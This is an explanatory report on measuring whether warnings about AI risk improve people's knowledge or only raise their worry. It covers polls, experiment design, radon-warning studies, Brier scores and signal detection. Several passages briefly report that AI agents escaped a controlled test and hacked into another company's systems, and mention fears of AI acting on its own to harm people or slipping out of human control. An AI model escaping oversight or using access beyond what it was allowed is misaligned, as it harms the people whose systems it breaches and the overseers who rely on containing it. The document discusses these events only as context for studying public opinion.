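# Measuring whether AI risk communication informs people or only alarms them

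## What a warning about AI can change in its audience

Risk communication is the practice of telling people about dangers, and also the research on how they respond. Researchers have long worked on hazards such as smoking, floods and radon in houses. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer subject, and warnings about it cover harms as different as lost jobs, cyberattacks by criminals using AI tools, and the possibility that humans lose control of highly capable systems, which then kill much or all of humanity. A risk message is any text, talk, film or conversation meant to tell people about such a danger.

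A risk message can make people's beliefs about the danger more accurate, and it can also make them more worried. People who write or judge warnings easily confuse the two effects, and most studies measure only worry, which takes a single question and needs no answer key. A worried audience may have understood the danger or may only have reacted to the message's tone, and the worry score would be the same in either case.

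### From message to action

A message can fail at any of several steps before a reader acts on it. The reader first has to notice it. In September 2026, 69 percent of Americans told the polling company Ipsos that they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). Following the news is different from knowledge, which is what a person can state correctly, such as what happened in an incident, who gave the warning, or what an AI agent is (a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself).

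People base their perceived risk, meaning how likely and how bad they judge a harm to be, partly on what they know. Concern is how worried they say they are, and it can change without any change in what they know. People also feel emotions other than worry about AI. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that half of Americans described themselves as worried about AI in August 2026, while the share who said they were angry had risen from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent.

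How people respond to a worrying message depends partly on what they think can be done. Efficacy is the belief that a recommended action works and that one can carry it out. Fatalism is the belief that the outcome will be much the same whatever anyone does. Psychologists have studied efficacy mostly through fear appeals, messages that describe a threat in order to change attitudes or behaviour. A smoker who sees a fear appeal at least knows which behaviour it is about, but the recommended action is much less obvious to someone who has just read about runaway AI.

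Readers who distrust the messenger may discount the warning, and the warning may change how much they trust the companies and agencies it describes. Trust in the leaders of AI companies was already low in September 2026, when Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 24 percent of Americans had some or a lot of trust in them and 74 percent had little or none. A warning can also change support for particular policies and, finally, action, such as voting on the issue, giving money or writing to a representative.

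The order is only rough. A picture can frighten someone who has not yet formed any estimate, and the fright may then push the estimate up. A strong answer at one step also need not carry over to the next. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument conducted between May 29 and June 3, 2026. In that poll, 27 percent said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, yet only 6 percent of all voters named AI among their top two issues. The title claims that these voters don't care, but a question about top issues cannot show that. Some may indeed not care, while others may care a good deal but think that their votes will make no difference.

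### Why knowledge and worry can move separately

An invented reader, Ruth, knows little about AI and calls herself "somewhat concerned" about it. She reads a long, dry article about an AI agent that got out of a test and broke into another company's computers. Afterwards she can explain what the agent did, and she no longer believes that an AI would need a robot body to do any damage. When asked again how worried she is, she still answers "somewhat concerned". If she had instead watched a two-minute clip, with ominous music, in which a scientist tells viewers that humanity may not survive, she might well have switched to "very concerned" without learning anything about AI agents.

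Researchers who asked Ruth only about her concern would conclude that the clip worked and the article did nothing. They would learn more by also asking her to rate how plausible she finds a list of true and false claims about AI. After the article, she should rate the true claims higher and the false ones lower. The ability to tell true claims from false ones, or larger risks from smaller ones, is called discrimination. After the clip, she might rate every alarming claim as more plausible, including the false ones. A general tendency to answer higher or lower regardless of the item is called response bias.

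Ruth's alarm could still be right. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within the next decade at more than 10 percent, Reuters reported. Suppose Ruth adopts that figure and becomes very concerned. Her concern is reasonable if the true chance is anywhere near 10 percent, but she and Hubinger are badly mistaken if it is one in a million. She would give the same answer on a worry scale in both cases. Calm can also be a mistake, depending on the true chance. And two people may agree that the chance is 1 percent but worry to different degrees without either being mistaken, because one of them has small children or simply minds the prospect more.

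To score a belief, researchers need a benchmark, such as a later outcome, an established fact or the estimates of a panel of forecasters. With enough predictions, they can check calibration, which is how closely the probabilities people state match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated person gives each of many events a 10 percent chance, about one in ten happens. Researchers can't check predictions of human extinction this way, so they have to use substitutes, including predictions about nearer events, which they can grade with scoring rules (formulas that compare a stated probability with what happened).

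### How a survey experiment works

The effect of a message is the difference between how people answer after reading it and how the same people would have answered without it. Researchers can't observe both, so they use survey experiments, in which they randomly assign people to different messages and compare the groups' answers. For example, a computer might assign half of 600 participants to read a warning about AI and the other half, the control group, to read an article of the same length on another subject. Because assignment is random, the two groups will be alike on average in age, politics, temperament and everything the researchers didn't ask about. If their later answers differ by more than chance would readily produce, researchers can attribute the difference to what the groups read.

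Many researchers ask their questions both before and after the reading. Suppose both groups start at an average of 50 on a concern scale from 0 to 100, and afterwards the warned group averages 58 and the control group 52. The effect of the warning is then 6 points rather than 8, because concern also rose by 2 points among people who read no warning. Answering ten minutes of questions about AI might be enough to cause that rise. The measured effect also depends on what the control group reads. If it reads an article on gardening, the measured effect includes any change that comes from simply thinking about AI. Using a neutral article on AI instead removes most of that change from the comparison.

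A study by Clearer Thinking, an organisation that makes online reasoning tools, shows why a control group is useful. Clearer Thinking asked 403 participants how concerned they were about AI in general, took them through 16 possible harms one at a time in random order, and then asked about their general concern again. Because all the participants went through the whole list, a rise in general concern could come from the information, from the repeated questions, or from a demand effect, in which participants change their answers because they guess what the researcher wants. A control group that answered the same questions without seeing the list would have helped to isolate the effect of repetition. It would have helped less with the demand effect, because the purpose of a list of harms is easy to guess.

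Six points on one scale are hard to compare with half a point on another. Researchers therefore divide the difference between the groups by the standard deviation of the answers, a measure of how widely the answers spread around their average. The result is an effect size, written *d*:

$$d = \frac{\text{average with message} - \text{average in control group}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

If the standard deviation on the 0-to-100 scale is 25, the 6-point difference is 0.24 standard deviations, or a *d* of 0.24. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, which here equal 5 and 12.5 points. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who read the message scores higher than 58 percent of the control group at a *d* of 0.2 and 69 percent at 0.5, compared with 50 percent if the message had no effect. The two groups therefore overlap heavily even at 0.5.

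Small shifts can still look large in a headline. Suppose the control group averages 50 and "very concerned" means any score above 75. About 16 percent of the control group would be very concerned, compared with 21 percent of the message group if *d* is 0.2 and 31 percent if it is 0.5. Small effects also take many participants to detect. Researchers need close to 400 people in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting a *d* of 0.2 at the usual threshold of statistical significance, but only about 64 for a *d* of 0.5.

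A larger *d* need not mean a better message. Ruth's two-minute clip could produce a *d* of 0.5 on concern and zero on knowledge.

### American opinion in autumn 2026

An opinion poll puts the same questions to everyone, but the pollster does not control what people have read beforehand. Polls are good at measuring how concerned people are, and concern in the United States was high in the autumn of 2026. Between September 24 and 28, the AP-NORC Center, a partnership of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development in the country. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64 percent considered it too fast and 8 percent too slow. Another 27 percent chose "about right", according to the Associated Press story *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders,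 2026).

Quinnipiac asked respondents, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In results it released on September 30, 38 percent were very concerned, 35 percent somewhat concerned, 14 percent not so concerned and 11 percent not concerned at all. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on September 18, reported that a majority worried AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that the public wanted to slow development without stopping it.

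Survey results on attitudes to AI depend partly on how the question is worded. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys, all based on random samples of the population. When the Pew Research Center asked how the increased use of AI in daily life made people feel, 52 percent were "more concerned than excited", 9 percent were "more excited than concerned", and 37 percent chose the middle answer. In March, Quinnipiac asked whether AI would "do more good than harm or do more harm than good" in people's day-to-day lives. It offered no middle option, and 34 percent chose good and 55 percent chose harm. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, regardless of the wording.

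Roser also describes the 73 percent in Quinnipiac's September poll who were very or somewhat concerned about human survival as people who "believe there is a risk". That is a natural reading, but they were answering a question about worry, not belief, and were not asked to estimate the chance. Someone who puts it at one in a thousand and someone who puts it at one in two can both be very concerned.

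The size of the party gap also depends on the question. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans found the pace too fast, a gap of 22 points, whereas Pew found a gap of 7 points in the share who were more concerned than excited. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a September 18 to 21 poll, reported that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

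### What polls before and after a warning leave open

There were many public warnings about AI in September 2026. A researcher left Anthropic over the fear that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and Reuters reported his departure together with Hubinger's estimate. OpenAI had disclosed that its agents escaped a controlled test over the summer and hacked into another company's systems. Leaders of the companies that build the most advanced models were also calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, as Ortutay and Sanders noted. News reports soon linked public opinion to these events. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk "in the wake of warnings from industry figures". Readers could easily take that phrase to mean that the warnings caused the concern, though it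 only places one after the other.

Pollsters measured modest changes across the wave. Ipsos found that 39 percent of Americans said in September that AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 percent in August. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin on the difference is about 4 points, so the rise could be chance. On Quinnipiac's question about good and harm in daily life, 55 percent answered "more harm" in March (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) and 53 percent did in September.

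Much of the concern began well before the wave. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023 and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. Gallup (2026) found in May that Americans' attitudes toward AI had worsened after two years of improvement, so a further decline in September may only have continued that trend. Four of Roser's five surveys also predate the wave. The fifth is the October Ipsos poll reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), in which 17 percent called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2 percent "extremely good".

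Even a much larger jump in September would have left the cause unclear. The warnings came alongside news of the hacks that prompted some of them, and during an election campaign in which data centers had become an issue. There was no control group of Americans who lived through the same month without the warnings. Comparing the 69 percent who followed the news with those who did not would not help much, since people who already worry about AI are probably more inclined to read about it. If the polls had stayed flat, that would not show that the warnings had no effect, because they could have raised concern while something else, such as growing familiarity with the products, lowered it.

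People's answers about how concerned they are cannot show whether their beliefs became more accurate. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity in 2023, compared with 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives in 2026. Liberals may have taken in evidence that conservatives ignored, or they may have picked up a general mood of worry, and the percentages are consistent with both explanations. To tell them apart, pollsters would have had to ask both groups, in both years, questions whose answers could be checked, such as factual questions about AI incidents or how likely certain near-term events were.

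## Tests of a good risk message from radon and other hazards

Researchers studying older hazards also needed ways to tell whether a warning had taught people anything. Much of their best evidence comes from studies of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into houses and causes lung cancer. A cheap kit can measure the radon in a house, and scientists can estimate the cancer risk at each level, so researchers can compare how worried homeowners are with how worried they have reason to be.

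### Informing and influencing

*Improving Risk Communication* (1989), an influential report by the US National Research Council, distinguishes between informing people, which means helping them understand a choice well enough to make it according to their own values, and influencing them, which means moving them towards a particular belief or action. An anti-drug campaign with famous athletes may satisfy its sponsors by keeping some teenagers off heroin, even if the teenagers learn nothing new about the drug. The council counted risk communication as successful only if people ended up better informed. It rejected changes in behaviour as a test of informed choice, because someone can know all the risks of smoking or skydiving and still choose to do it.

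The council set two conditions for a good risk message in public debates, which include most warnings about AI. The people affected should understand the issues better, and they should be satisfied that they are adequately informed, given what is known. It added the second condition because people tend to reject even accurate information from a source they mistrust. The council did not expect every citizen to study every risk, but people do need to be confident that some well-informed person or group with similar values is representing them.

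The National Research Council did not want to make the senders of risk messages more persuasive, and it warned that more credible and readable messages might only help agencies and companies push their own views. By this standard, an advocacy group's film that wins support for a pause in AI development could fail as risk communication, as could an AI company's reassuring advertisement.

### The New York radon trial

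"Better informed" can mean several things, and a message that does well on one measure may do badly on another, as an experiment in New York State showed. A state agency was measuring radon in about 2,300 houses, and officials wanted homeowners to deal with high levels without becoming unduly anxious. *Conventional Wisdom on Risk Communication and Evidence from a Field Experiment* (Johnson and Fisher, 1989) describes how researchers interviewed the homeowners in the summer of 1986, sent them their first readings in December with one of six explanations, and interviewed them again.

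Four of the explanations were booklets with much the same facts. Two gave the number of lung cancer cases to expect per 1,000 people at various radon levels, and the other two used words instead. Within each pair, one booklet told readers what to do and the other encouraged them to judge for themselves. The remaining explanations were a brochure from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and a one-page fact sheet. The researchers assigned all six explanations at random, except that only homeowners with low readings could get the fact sheet.

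No explanation was best on every test. Readers of the booklet that used words rather than numbers and encouraged judgement improved most on a radon quiz. The two booklets with numbers brought perceived risk closest to measured risk. The EPA brochure and the booklets that gave instructions most reduced people's demand for further information. The fact sheet did poorly on all three tests, according to the trial's interim report, *Communicating radon risk effectively*.

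Smith and Desvousges (1988), in *Risk Perception, Learning, and Individual Behavior*, followed about 800 of the homeowners through a second set of readings a year later. They modelled perceived risk after each reading as a sum:

$$R_{\text{after}} = a_0 + a_1 R_{\text{before}} + a_2 Z + b_j + e$$

*R* is how serious a homeowner judges the radon risk to be, *Z* is the radon reading, *b<sub>j</sub>* is the effect of explanation *j* compared with the fact sheet, and *e* is everything not in the model. If *a*<sub>2</sub> is positive, people with higher readings judge the risk to be more serious. *b<sub>j</sub>* shifts the judgments of everyone given explanation *j* by the same amount, whatever their radon reading.

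After the first reading, *a*<sub>2</sub> was clearly positive, so homeowners had responded to the measurements. The booklets with numbers had a negative *b<sub>j</sub>*, so their readers saw less risk than readers of the fact sheet did. The fact sheet had left people whose readings were low needlessly concerned. Smith, Desvousges and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Can public information programs affect risk perceptions?*, a reprint of an analysis from the 1980s, that officials may cause alarm when they say very little in order to avoid it.

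The model uses the same *a*<sub>2</sub> for every booklet, so it cannot show whether any booklet made homeowners more sensitive to their own radon readings. That matters for the result on perceived and measured risk, because a booklet that simply calmed everyone would also have narrowed the gap between the two. Most readings were low, and Johnson and Fisher estimated, from admittedly imperfect measures, that the risk message homeowners took away was on average about ten times larger than the technical estimate.

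### Seven criteria

*Some Criteria for Evaluating Risk Messages* (Weinstein and Sandman, 1993) lists seven criteria for messages that explain how large a risk is and illustrates them with a test of radon messages.

A test of comprehension measures whether people understand the message. Having heard of a hazard is a poor substitute for understanding it. In *Radon awareness, testing, and remediation survey among New York State residents* (2000), 82 percent of 1,209 respondents had heard of radon but only 21 percent were "knowledgeably aware" of it. Understanding can also change one belief without changing another. In *Using information provision and interactive risk maps to motivate testing for radon* (2022), Timmons and Lunn gave 1,700 Irish adults a quiz and showed a random half the correct answers. Those who saw the answers believed more strongly that exposure to radon would harm them, but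 thought it no more likely that they were exposed. That seems sensible, since people can learn little about a particular house from general facts about radon.

The agreement criterion measures whether people accept the message's recommendation or its interpretation of the risk. It doesn't match the council's standard well, because a reader can fully understand a warning and still reject the advice. People can also agree because they have misunderstood. The EPA advises homeowners to reduce radon at 4 picocuries per litre of air, but the risk rises gradually, and a house at 3.9 is hardly safer than one at 4.1. Smith and Desvousges suspected that readers of the New York booklet with instructions and no numbers took the guideline as a border between safe and unsafe. Yet *Do Risk Information Programs Promote Mitigating Behavior?* (Smith, Desvousges and Payne, 1995) reports that firm instructions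 and an emphasis on a threshold seemed to make people more likely to reduce their radon. The message that gets the most houses repaired may therefore also leave readers with the false belief that radon below the threshold is safe.

Dose-response consistency means that people exposed to more of a hazard see a greater risk, or are readier to act, than people exposed to less of it. Hazard-response consistency is the same comparison between different hazards, such as a dangerous level of radon and a trace of some other pollutant. These two criteria are the most useful for separating learning from alarm, because an audience that is alarmed rather than informed worries more about everything, not only about the greater dangers.

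### Worry that follows the danger

*Communications to Reduce Risk Underestimation and Overestimation* (1998) reports a later experiment by the same research group, in which 1,402 homeowners read a news story about an imaginary neighbourhood and then a radiation result for "their" house. In one story the source was natural radon, and the lifetime risk of lung cancer was 40 in 1,000. In another, someone had illegally used sand from a nuclear waste site in the foundations, and the story gave readers reasons to distrust a state official. The second story sounds worse, but its risk was 1 in 100,000, which is 4,000 times smaller.

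Some homeowners received the cancer risk as a number. Others learned only that their level was 20 times higher than in normal outdoor air, for the radon, or 200 times lower, for the waste. Another group received the number with a chart that placed their level on a ladder and showed other causes of death and the EPA's guideline. Everyone then answered four questions about danger, likelihood, concern and fear, which together gave a perceived threat score from 4 to 23.

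| What homeowners received | Radon (40 in 1,000) | Nuclear waste (1 in 100,000) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk as a number | 13.88 | 12.57 | 1.31 |
| Comparison with normal air | 16.45 | 10.94 | 5.51 |
| Number and chart | 15.76 | 10.45 | 5.31 |

With the number alone, homeowners barely distinguished a serious risk from a negligible one, and the difference was not statistically significant. They were also equally ready to pay for repairs or move away. The chart quadrupled the difference in perceived threat. It did so by raising one score and lowering the other, so the average of the two hardly moved, from 13.2 to 13.1. Researchers who had looked only at average worry would have concluded that the chart did nothing. A frightening film that added 3 points to both scores would have looked far more effective, although the difference would have stayed at 1.31. (Signal detection analysis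 and Brier scores are more formal ways to measure how well people's answers track the truth.)

Dose-response consistency, meaning that people respond more strongly to larger risks, depended on the size of the risk. When the researchers raised the radon risk from 40 to 400 in 1,000, perceived threat rose by 2.3 points. For the waste, homeowners responded no differently to a risk of 1 in 100,000 than to a risk of 1 in 1,000,000.

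The tone of the story mattered more than that tenfold change. Another group read about the same 1-in-100,000 risk in a calmer story, in which the radiation came from natural uranium, and its threat score was nearly 3 points lower. The chart reduced perceived threat by about 2 points for readers of both stories, so explanation helped even when readers were angry.

Both successful formats could mislead people if used carelessly. The ladder ended at 10 picocuries, so the radon reading of 8 was near the top, but on a ladder ending at 100 it would have been near the bottom. *High Risk or Low* (Sandman, Weinstein and Miller, 1994) describes earlier experiments in which moving a level from a quarter to three-quarters of the way up the ladder had about the same effect on perceived threat as doubling the risk. A comparison with normal levels can also mislead, because many times a harmless background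 level may still be harmless. The homes were also imaginary, and people may react differently to a real result.

Results from real homes were more mixed. After the New York homeowners received their mostly low readings, their average rating of radon's seriousness fell from 4.2 to 3.4 on a 10-point scale. But their rating for hazardous waste also fell, from 4.3 to 3.6, although Johnson, Fisher and their colleagues had told them nothing new about waste. Part of the drop for radon may have come from general reassurance, or from answering the same questions twice, rather than from learning about radon.

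The Irish experiment gave a clearer result on whether concern matches the level of risk. Timmons and Lunn gave people maps of the radon risk in their areas. Some maps had two risk categories, and others added a "moderate" category between them. The extra category raised perceived risk among people in moderate areas, where about 10 percent of houses probably have high radon levels, but not in high-risk areas, where at least 20 percent probably do. If the extra category had only spread alarm, one would expect worry to rise in both areas.

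Researchers can apply the same test to pieces of evidence. In *Lay and expert interpretations of cancer cluster evidence*, participants judged whether each of 23 facts made it more or less likely that something in a town was causing cancer cases. By the principles of epidemiology, some facts should have raised the likelihood, some lowered it, and some made no difference. Laypeople took all of the neutral facts and more than half of the reassuring ones as signs of an environmental cause, while experts took none of them that way.

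### When experts disagree

The next criterion is uniformity, which means that people who face the same risk respond in the same way. It makes more sense for probability estimates than for concern, because people can reasonably differ in how much the same risk concerns them. Even uniform estimates are hard to achieve when experts disagree.

Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1991), in *Communication of Ambiguous Risk Information*, studied how 646 people at a shopping mall in North Carolina responded to conflicting risk estimates. Participants imagined moving to one of two areas. For Area A, they saw two studies that disagreed about the risk of a nerve disease caused by pollution. For Area B, they saw a single known risk, which the computer adjusted until they found the two areas equally attractive. Someone who gave both studies equal weight would reach that point when Area B's risk equaled the average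 of the two estimates.

When the two studies' estimates were 150 and 200 cases per million, nearly everyone stayed close to the average of 175. When the estimates were 110 and 240, the average was still 175, but 13 of 58 people settled on 240. The order also mattered. With the higher estimate first, only 1 of 29 people settled on 240, and 4 settled on 110. This effect was stronger when participants knew that one study was more recent: 23 of 94 adopted 240 when it was the later estimate, and 18 of 74 adopted 110 when that came later.

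Most people did not react in these extreme ways, and the median answer for 110 and 240 was only 180. It can also be reasonable to trust the newer study, which may be better. The method also mixes belief with preference, since someone who thinks 175 is the best estimate might still accept a slightly higher risk to avoid the uncertain area. But *Smoking Status and Public Responses to Ambiguous Scientific Risk Evidence* (Viscusi, Magat and Huber, 1999) also reports that people gave disproportionate weight to the high estimate regardless of its source, especially when experts disagreed.

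Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are much further apart than 110 and 240. Two readers of the same article could form very different beliefs because one remembered the highest figure and the other remembered the last one.

### Approval and acceptable mistakes

Audience evaluation measures whether people found the message helpful, accurate and clear. Approval is worth having, but people do not always learn more from the messages they rate higher. In the experiment with the nuclear waste story, homeowners rated the clarity of the risk information from 1 to 4. The chart scored 3.46, the number alone 3.23 and the comparison with normal air 3.10. But the comparison helped people distinguish the two risks about as well as the chart did, and much better than the number alone.

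Every message will leave some people mistaken, so Weinstein and Sandman's last criterion is whether the mistakes are mostly of the more acceptable kind. Suppose two radon brochures each mislead 10 readers in 100. One leaves ten people with dangerous levels unconcerned, and the other persuades ten people with safe levels to pay for repairs. Both brochures could have the same average error score, but people may die because of the first. The second also does harm, because it causes anxiety, wastes money and, like any false alarm, makes the sender somewhat less credible.

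### Finding out what people already believe

All seven criteria apply to a finished message, while the mental models method helps people write one. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman developed the method because experts often guess wrongly about what the public needs to know.

The method starts with an expert model, a diagram of how a harm comes about and what can prevent it. For radon, the diagram shows the gas moving from the soil through cracks in the foundation into the air of the house and then into the lungs, and it includes testing and repairs as ways to intervene. Researchers then interview ordinary people, beginning with an open request such as "Tell me about radon" to avoid suggesting answers. They compare the answers with the diagram to find gaps and mistakes, and survey a larger sample to see how common each belief is. Finally, they write a message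 about the beliefs that matter most for people's decisions, test it on readers and revise it.

An accurate message can be useless if readers hold a mistaken belief that its writers did not expect. American research that Timmons and Lunn cite, including work by Bostrom, Fischhoff and Morgan, found that people often confuse radon with carbon monoxide, and that many think it causes immediate symptoms such as headaches. A homeowner who believes this may conclude that the house is safe because nobody has a headache, and more statistics on lung cancer would not correct that mistake.

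An open interview about AI could likewise have revealed Ruth's belief that an AI needs a robot body to do damage. The expert model would be harder to draw for AI than for radon. Some experts worry most about losing control of AI systems, others worry most about criminals using them, and others think both dangers are exaggerated. Researchers could draw a separate diagram for each view and start with the links the experts agree on, such as that a program with internet access can send messages and move money.

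### The criteria applied to AI

Each criterion can become a question about the readers of an AI warning:

| Criterion | Possible question |
|---|---|
| Comprehension | Can readers explain what the AI agent in the article did and how it got out of its test? |
| Agreement | Do they accept the article's conclusion, for example that outside experts should test new models? |
| Dose-response consistency | Do they see more danger in an agent that can spend money and run code without approval than in the same agent when it can only draft emails? |
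| Hazard-response consistency | Do they see more danger in an autonomous agent that manages a power grid than in a narrow tool that sorts the power company's post? |
| Uniformity | Do people who read the same description of a system give similar estimates of the chance of a specific harm? |
| Audience evaluation | Do enthusiasts and sceptics both find the article clear, accurate and useful? |
| Types of failure | Do mistaken readers mostly fear harmless tools or dismiss dangerous agents? |

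Nobody can measure a household's exposure to AI risk the way they can measure its exposure to radon. Each New York homeowner had a radon reading in picocuries, which scientists could translate into expected cancer cases. If AI killed everyone, every household would have been equally exposed, so researchers cannot compare highly exposed people with less exposed ones. They can do so roughly for some narrower harms, since a translator's job is probably more exposed to AI than a roofer's. Otherwise they have to vary the systems that people read about, as in the table. This measures how well people judge a described system, but their beliefs about their own risk could still be far off.

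Researchers also need to know which system in a pair is more dangerous. The labels "narrow" and "autonomous" are not enough to tell them, because a narrow tool for designing viruses could be far more dangerous than an autonomous agent that books restaurants. It would be safest to use pairs that experts rank the same way even when they disagree about the overall risk from AI. Still, readers could rank every pair correctly and overestimate or underestimate every danger a thousandfold.

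Researchers also cannot easily decide whether needless alarm or complacency is the worse mistake. For radon, they can weigh the cost of needless repairs against the lung cancers that necessary repairs would prevent. For AI, the judgment depends partly on the probability of catastrophe, which is disputed. Someone who puts it at 10 percent will accept frightening many readers needlessly to avoid leaving a few complacent, but someone who puts it at one in a million probably will not.

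## Scoring beliefs when the true risk is unknown

Nobody can measure the chance that AI kills everyone, but researchers can check other beliefs people hold about AI, such as what AI systems will be able to do next year or whether a reported incident happened. Forecasters score beliefs about future capabilities with probabilities, and psychologists score beliefs about reported incidents with quizzes of true and false claims.

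### The Brier score

The Brier score grades probability forecasts. For each event, researchers take the probability that someone stated, *p*, and subtract the outcome, *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. They square the difference and average over all *N* events:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25. If the true chance is *p* and a forecaster states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)². This is lowest when *q* equals *p*, so exaggerating the chance makes the expected score worse.

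Suppose people forecast ten possible AI harms for the coming year, and five of them happen. Before reading anything, everyone gives each harm a 50 percent chance. One group then reads message A, and another reads message B.

| | Harms that happen | Harms that don't | Average forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| After message A | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.29 |
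| After message B | 80% | 60% | 70% | 0.20 |

For message A, each harm that happens adds 0.3² = 0.09 and each harm that doesn't adds 0.7² = 0.49, for an average of 0.29. For message B, the figures are 0.04 and 0.36, for an average of 0.20. Both messages raise the average forecast by 20 points, so a researcher who measured only average alarm would miss that message A made its readers less accurate while message B made its readers more accurate.

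The improvement under B came from discrimination. Calibration actually got worse. Before reading, people were perfectly calibrated, since half of the events they rated at 50 percent happened. After message B, everything they rated at 80 percent happened and nothing they rated at 60 percent did. A standard formula splits the Brier score into these parts:

$$B = \text{calibration error} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

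Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, and uncertainty depends only on how many events happen. For message A the sum is 0.04 − 0 + 0.25, and for message B it is 0.20 − 0.25 + 0.25. Message B's readers can tell which harms will happen but have too little confidence in their forecasts, while message A's readers are only more pessimistic.

Pessimism can still be correct. If seven of the ten harms had happened, A's readers would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.21, better than the 0.25 for staying at 50 percent. A message that raises every forecast equally improves accuracy when people had been too calm, but it doesn't help them tell which harms are more likely.

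Two features of the Brier score matter for AI. First, it depends heavily on how hard the questions are. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that anyone can score well on whether the sun will rise tomorrow. A score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the scores of other people who answered the same questions. Second, the Brier score barely penalizes mistakes about rare events. Someone who puts a 1-in-100 risk at 1 in 1,000 is wrong by a factor of ten but adds only about 0.00008 to their expected score. Someone who says 55 percent when the true chance is 50 percent adds 0.0025, about thirty times as much.

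### Hits and false alarms

A difference like the one between messages A and B also arises in quizzes. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell signal from noise, starts with two percentages. The hit rate is the share of true claims that people call true. The false alarm rate is the share of false claims that they call true.

From these, researchers calculate sensitivity, written *d′*, which measures discrimination, and *c*, which measures response bias:

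$$d' = z(\text{hits}) - z(\text{false alarms}) \qquad c = -\frac{z(\text{hits}) + z(\text{false alarms})}{2}$$

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 60 percent becomes 0.25 and 40 percent becomes −0.25. A *d′* of zero means guessing. A negative *c* means that people lean towards "true", and a positive *c* means that they lean towards "false". (Despite the similar letter, *d′* is not the effect size *d*.)

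Suppose readers take a quiz about AI before and after a message. They start with 60 percent hits and 40 percent false alarms.

| | Hits | False alarms | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the message | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| After a message that changes only bias | 75% | 57% | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| After a message that teaches | 75% | 40% | 0.93 | −0.21 |

Hits rise by the same 15 points in both cases, so both messages would score the same on a quiz made up only of true claims. In the middle row, readers have become more willing to believe any claim on the quiz, true or false. In the bottom row, they recognise more of the true claims and believe no more of the false ones. Their *c* also moves a little, because they answer "true" more often.

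The true claims and the false claims in the quiz need a similar mix of alarming and reassuring ones. An alarming false claim might be that an AI has already launched a nuclear missile, and a reassuring true one that a chatbot cannot read its user's thoughts. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* lists three reasons why people accept false information: they may be poor at telling true from false, accept claims too easily in general, or accept claims that suit their side. A frightened reader might likewise accept alarming claims in particular. If every true claim were alarming and every false one reassuring, this bias would raise Ruth's hits and lower her false alarms after she watched the ominous two-minute clip, and she would seem to have learned a great deal.

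Quizzes also need enough claims. In *Investigation of relation between cyber hygiene and news veracity judgements*, participants judged four true news items and two false ones, so each person could get none, half or all of the false items right. Averages over many people are still usable with so few items, but individual scores are very rough.

### What happened when researchers checked for bias

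Research on misinformation shows how much this distinction can matter. In the online game *Bad News*, players pretend to spread fake news and gather followers with tricks such as impersonating people and floating conspiracy theories. More than a million people have played the game, and its designers hope that players will then recognise those tricks elsewhere. In early studies, players rated fake headlines as less reliable after the game than before, and the researchers took this as evidence that the game worked.

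A player who has become suspicious of all news would give the same ratings. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, therefore recommend that participants rate both true and false items, and that researchers use the difference between the average ratings as the main outcome. They also recommend reporting the ratings of true and false items separately, to show where any change came from. Most news that people see is true, so a game that lowers belief in everything could do more harm than good.

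Batailler, Brannon and colleagues had already used signal detection to separate the two effects in judgments of fake news. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, did the same for the games. They reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game about COVID-19, most of which had compared players with people who played Tetris or no game. Compared with these control groups, the games improved discrimination by an effect size of 0.08, which was not statistically significant. The games also made players more inclined to answer "false", with a statistically significant effect size of 0.41.

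The largest of the five studies, with 13,564 players, showed a small gain in discrimination. But its true headlines came from major news events, while the researchers made up the fake ones. Players had little reason to doubt the true headlines, so added suspicion could mostly affect how they judged the fake ones. An AI quiz would have the same flaw if its true claims were front-page news and its false claims were obscure.

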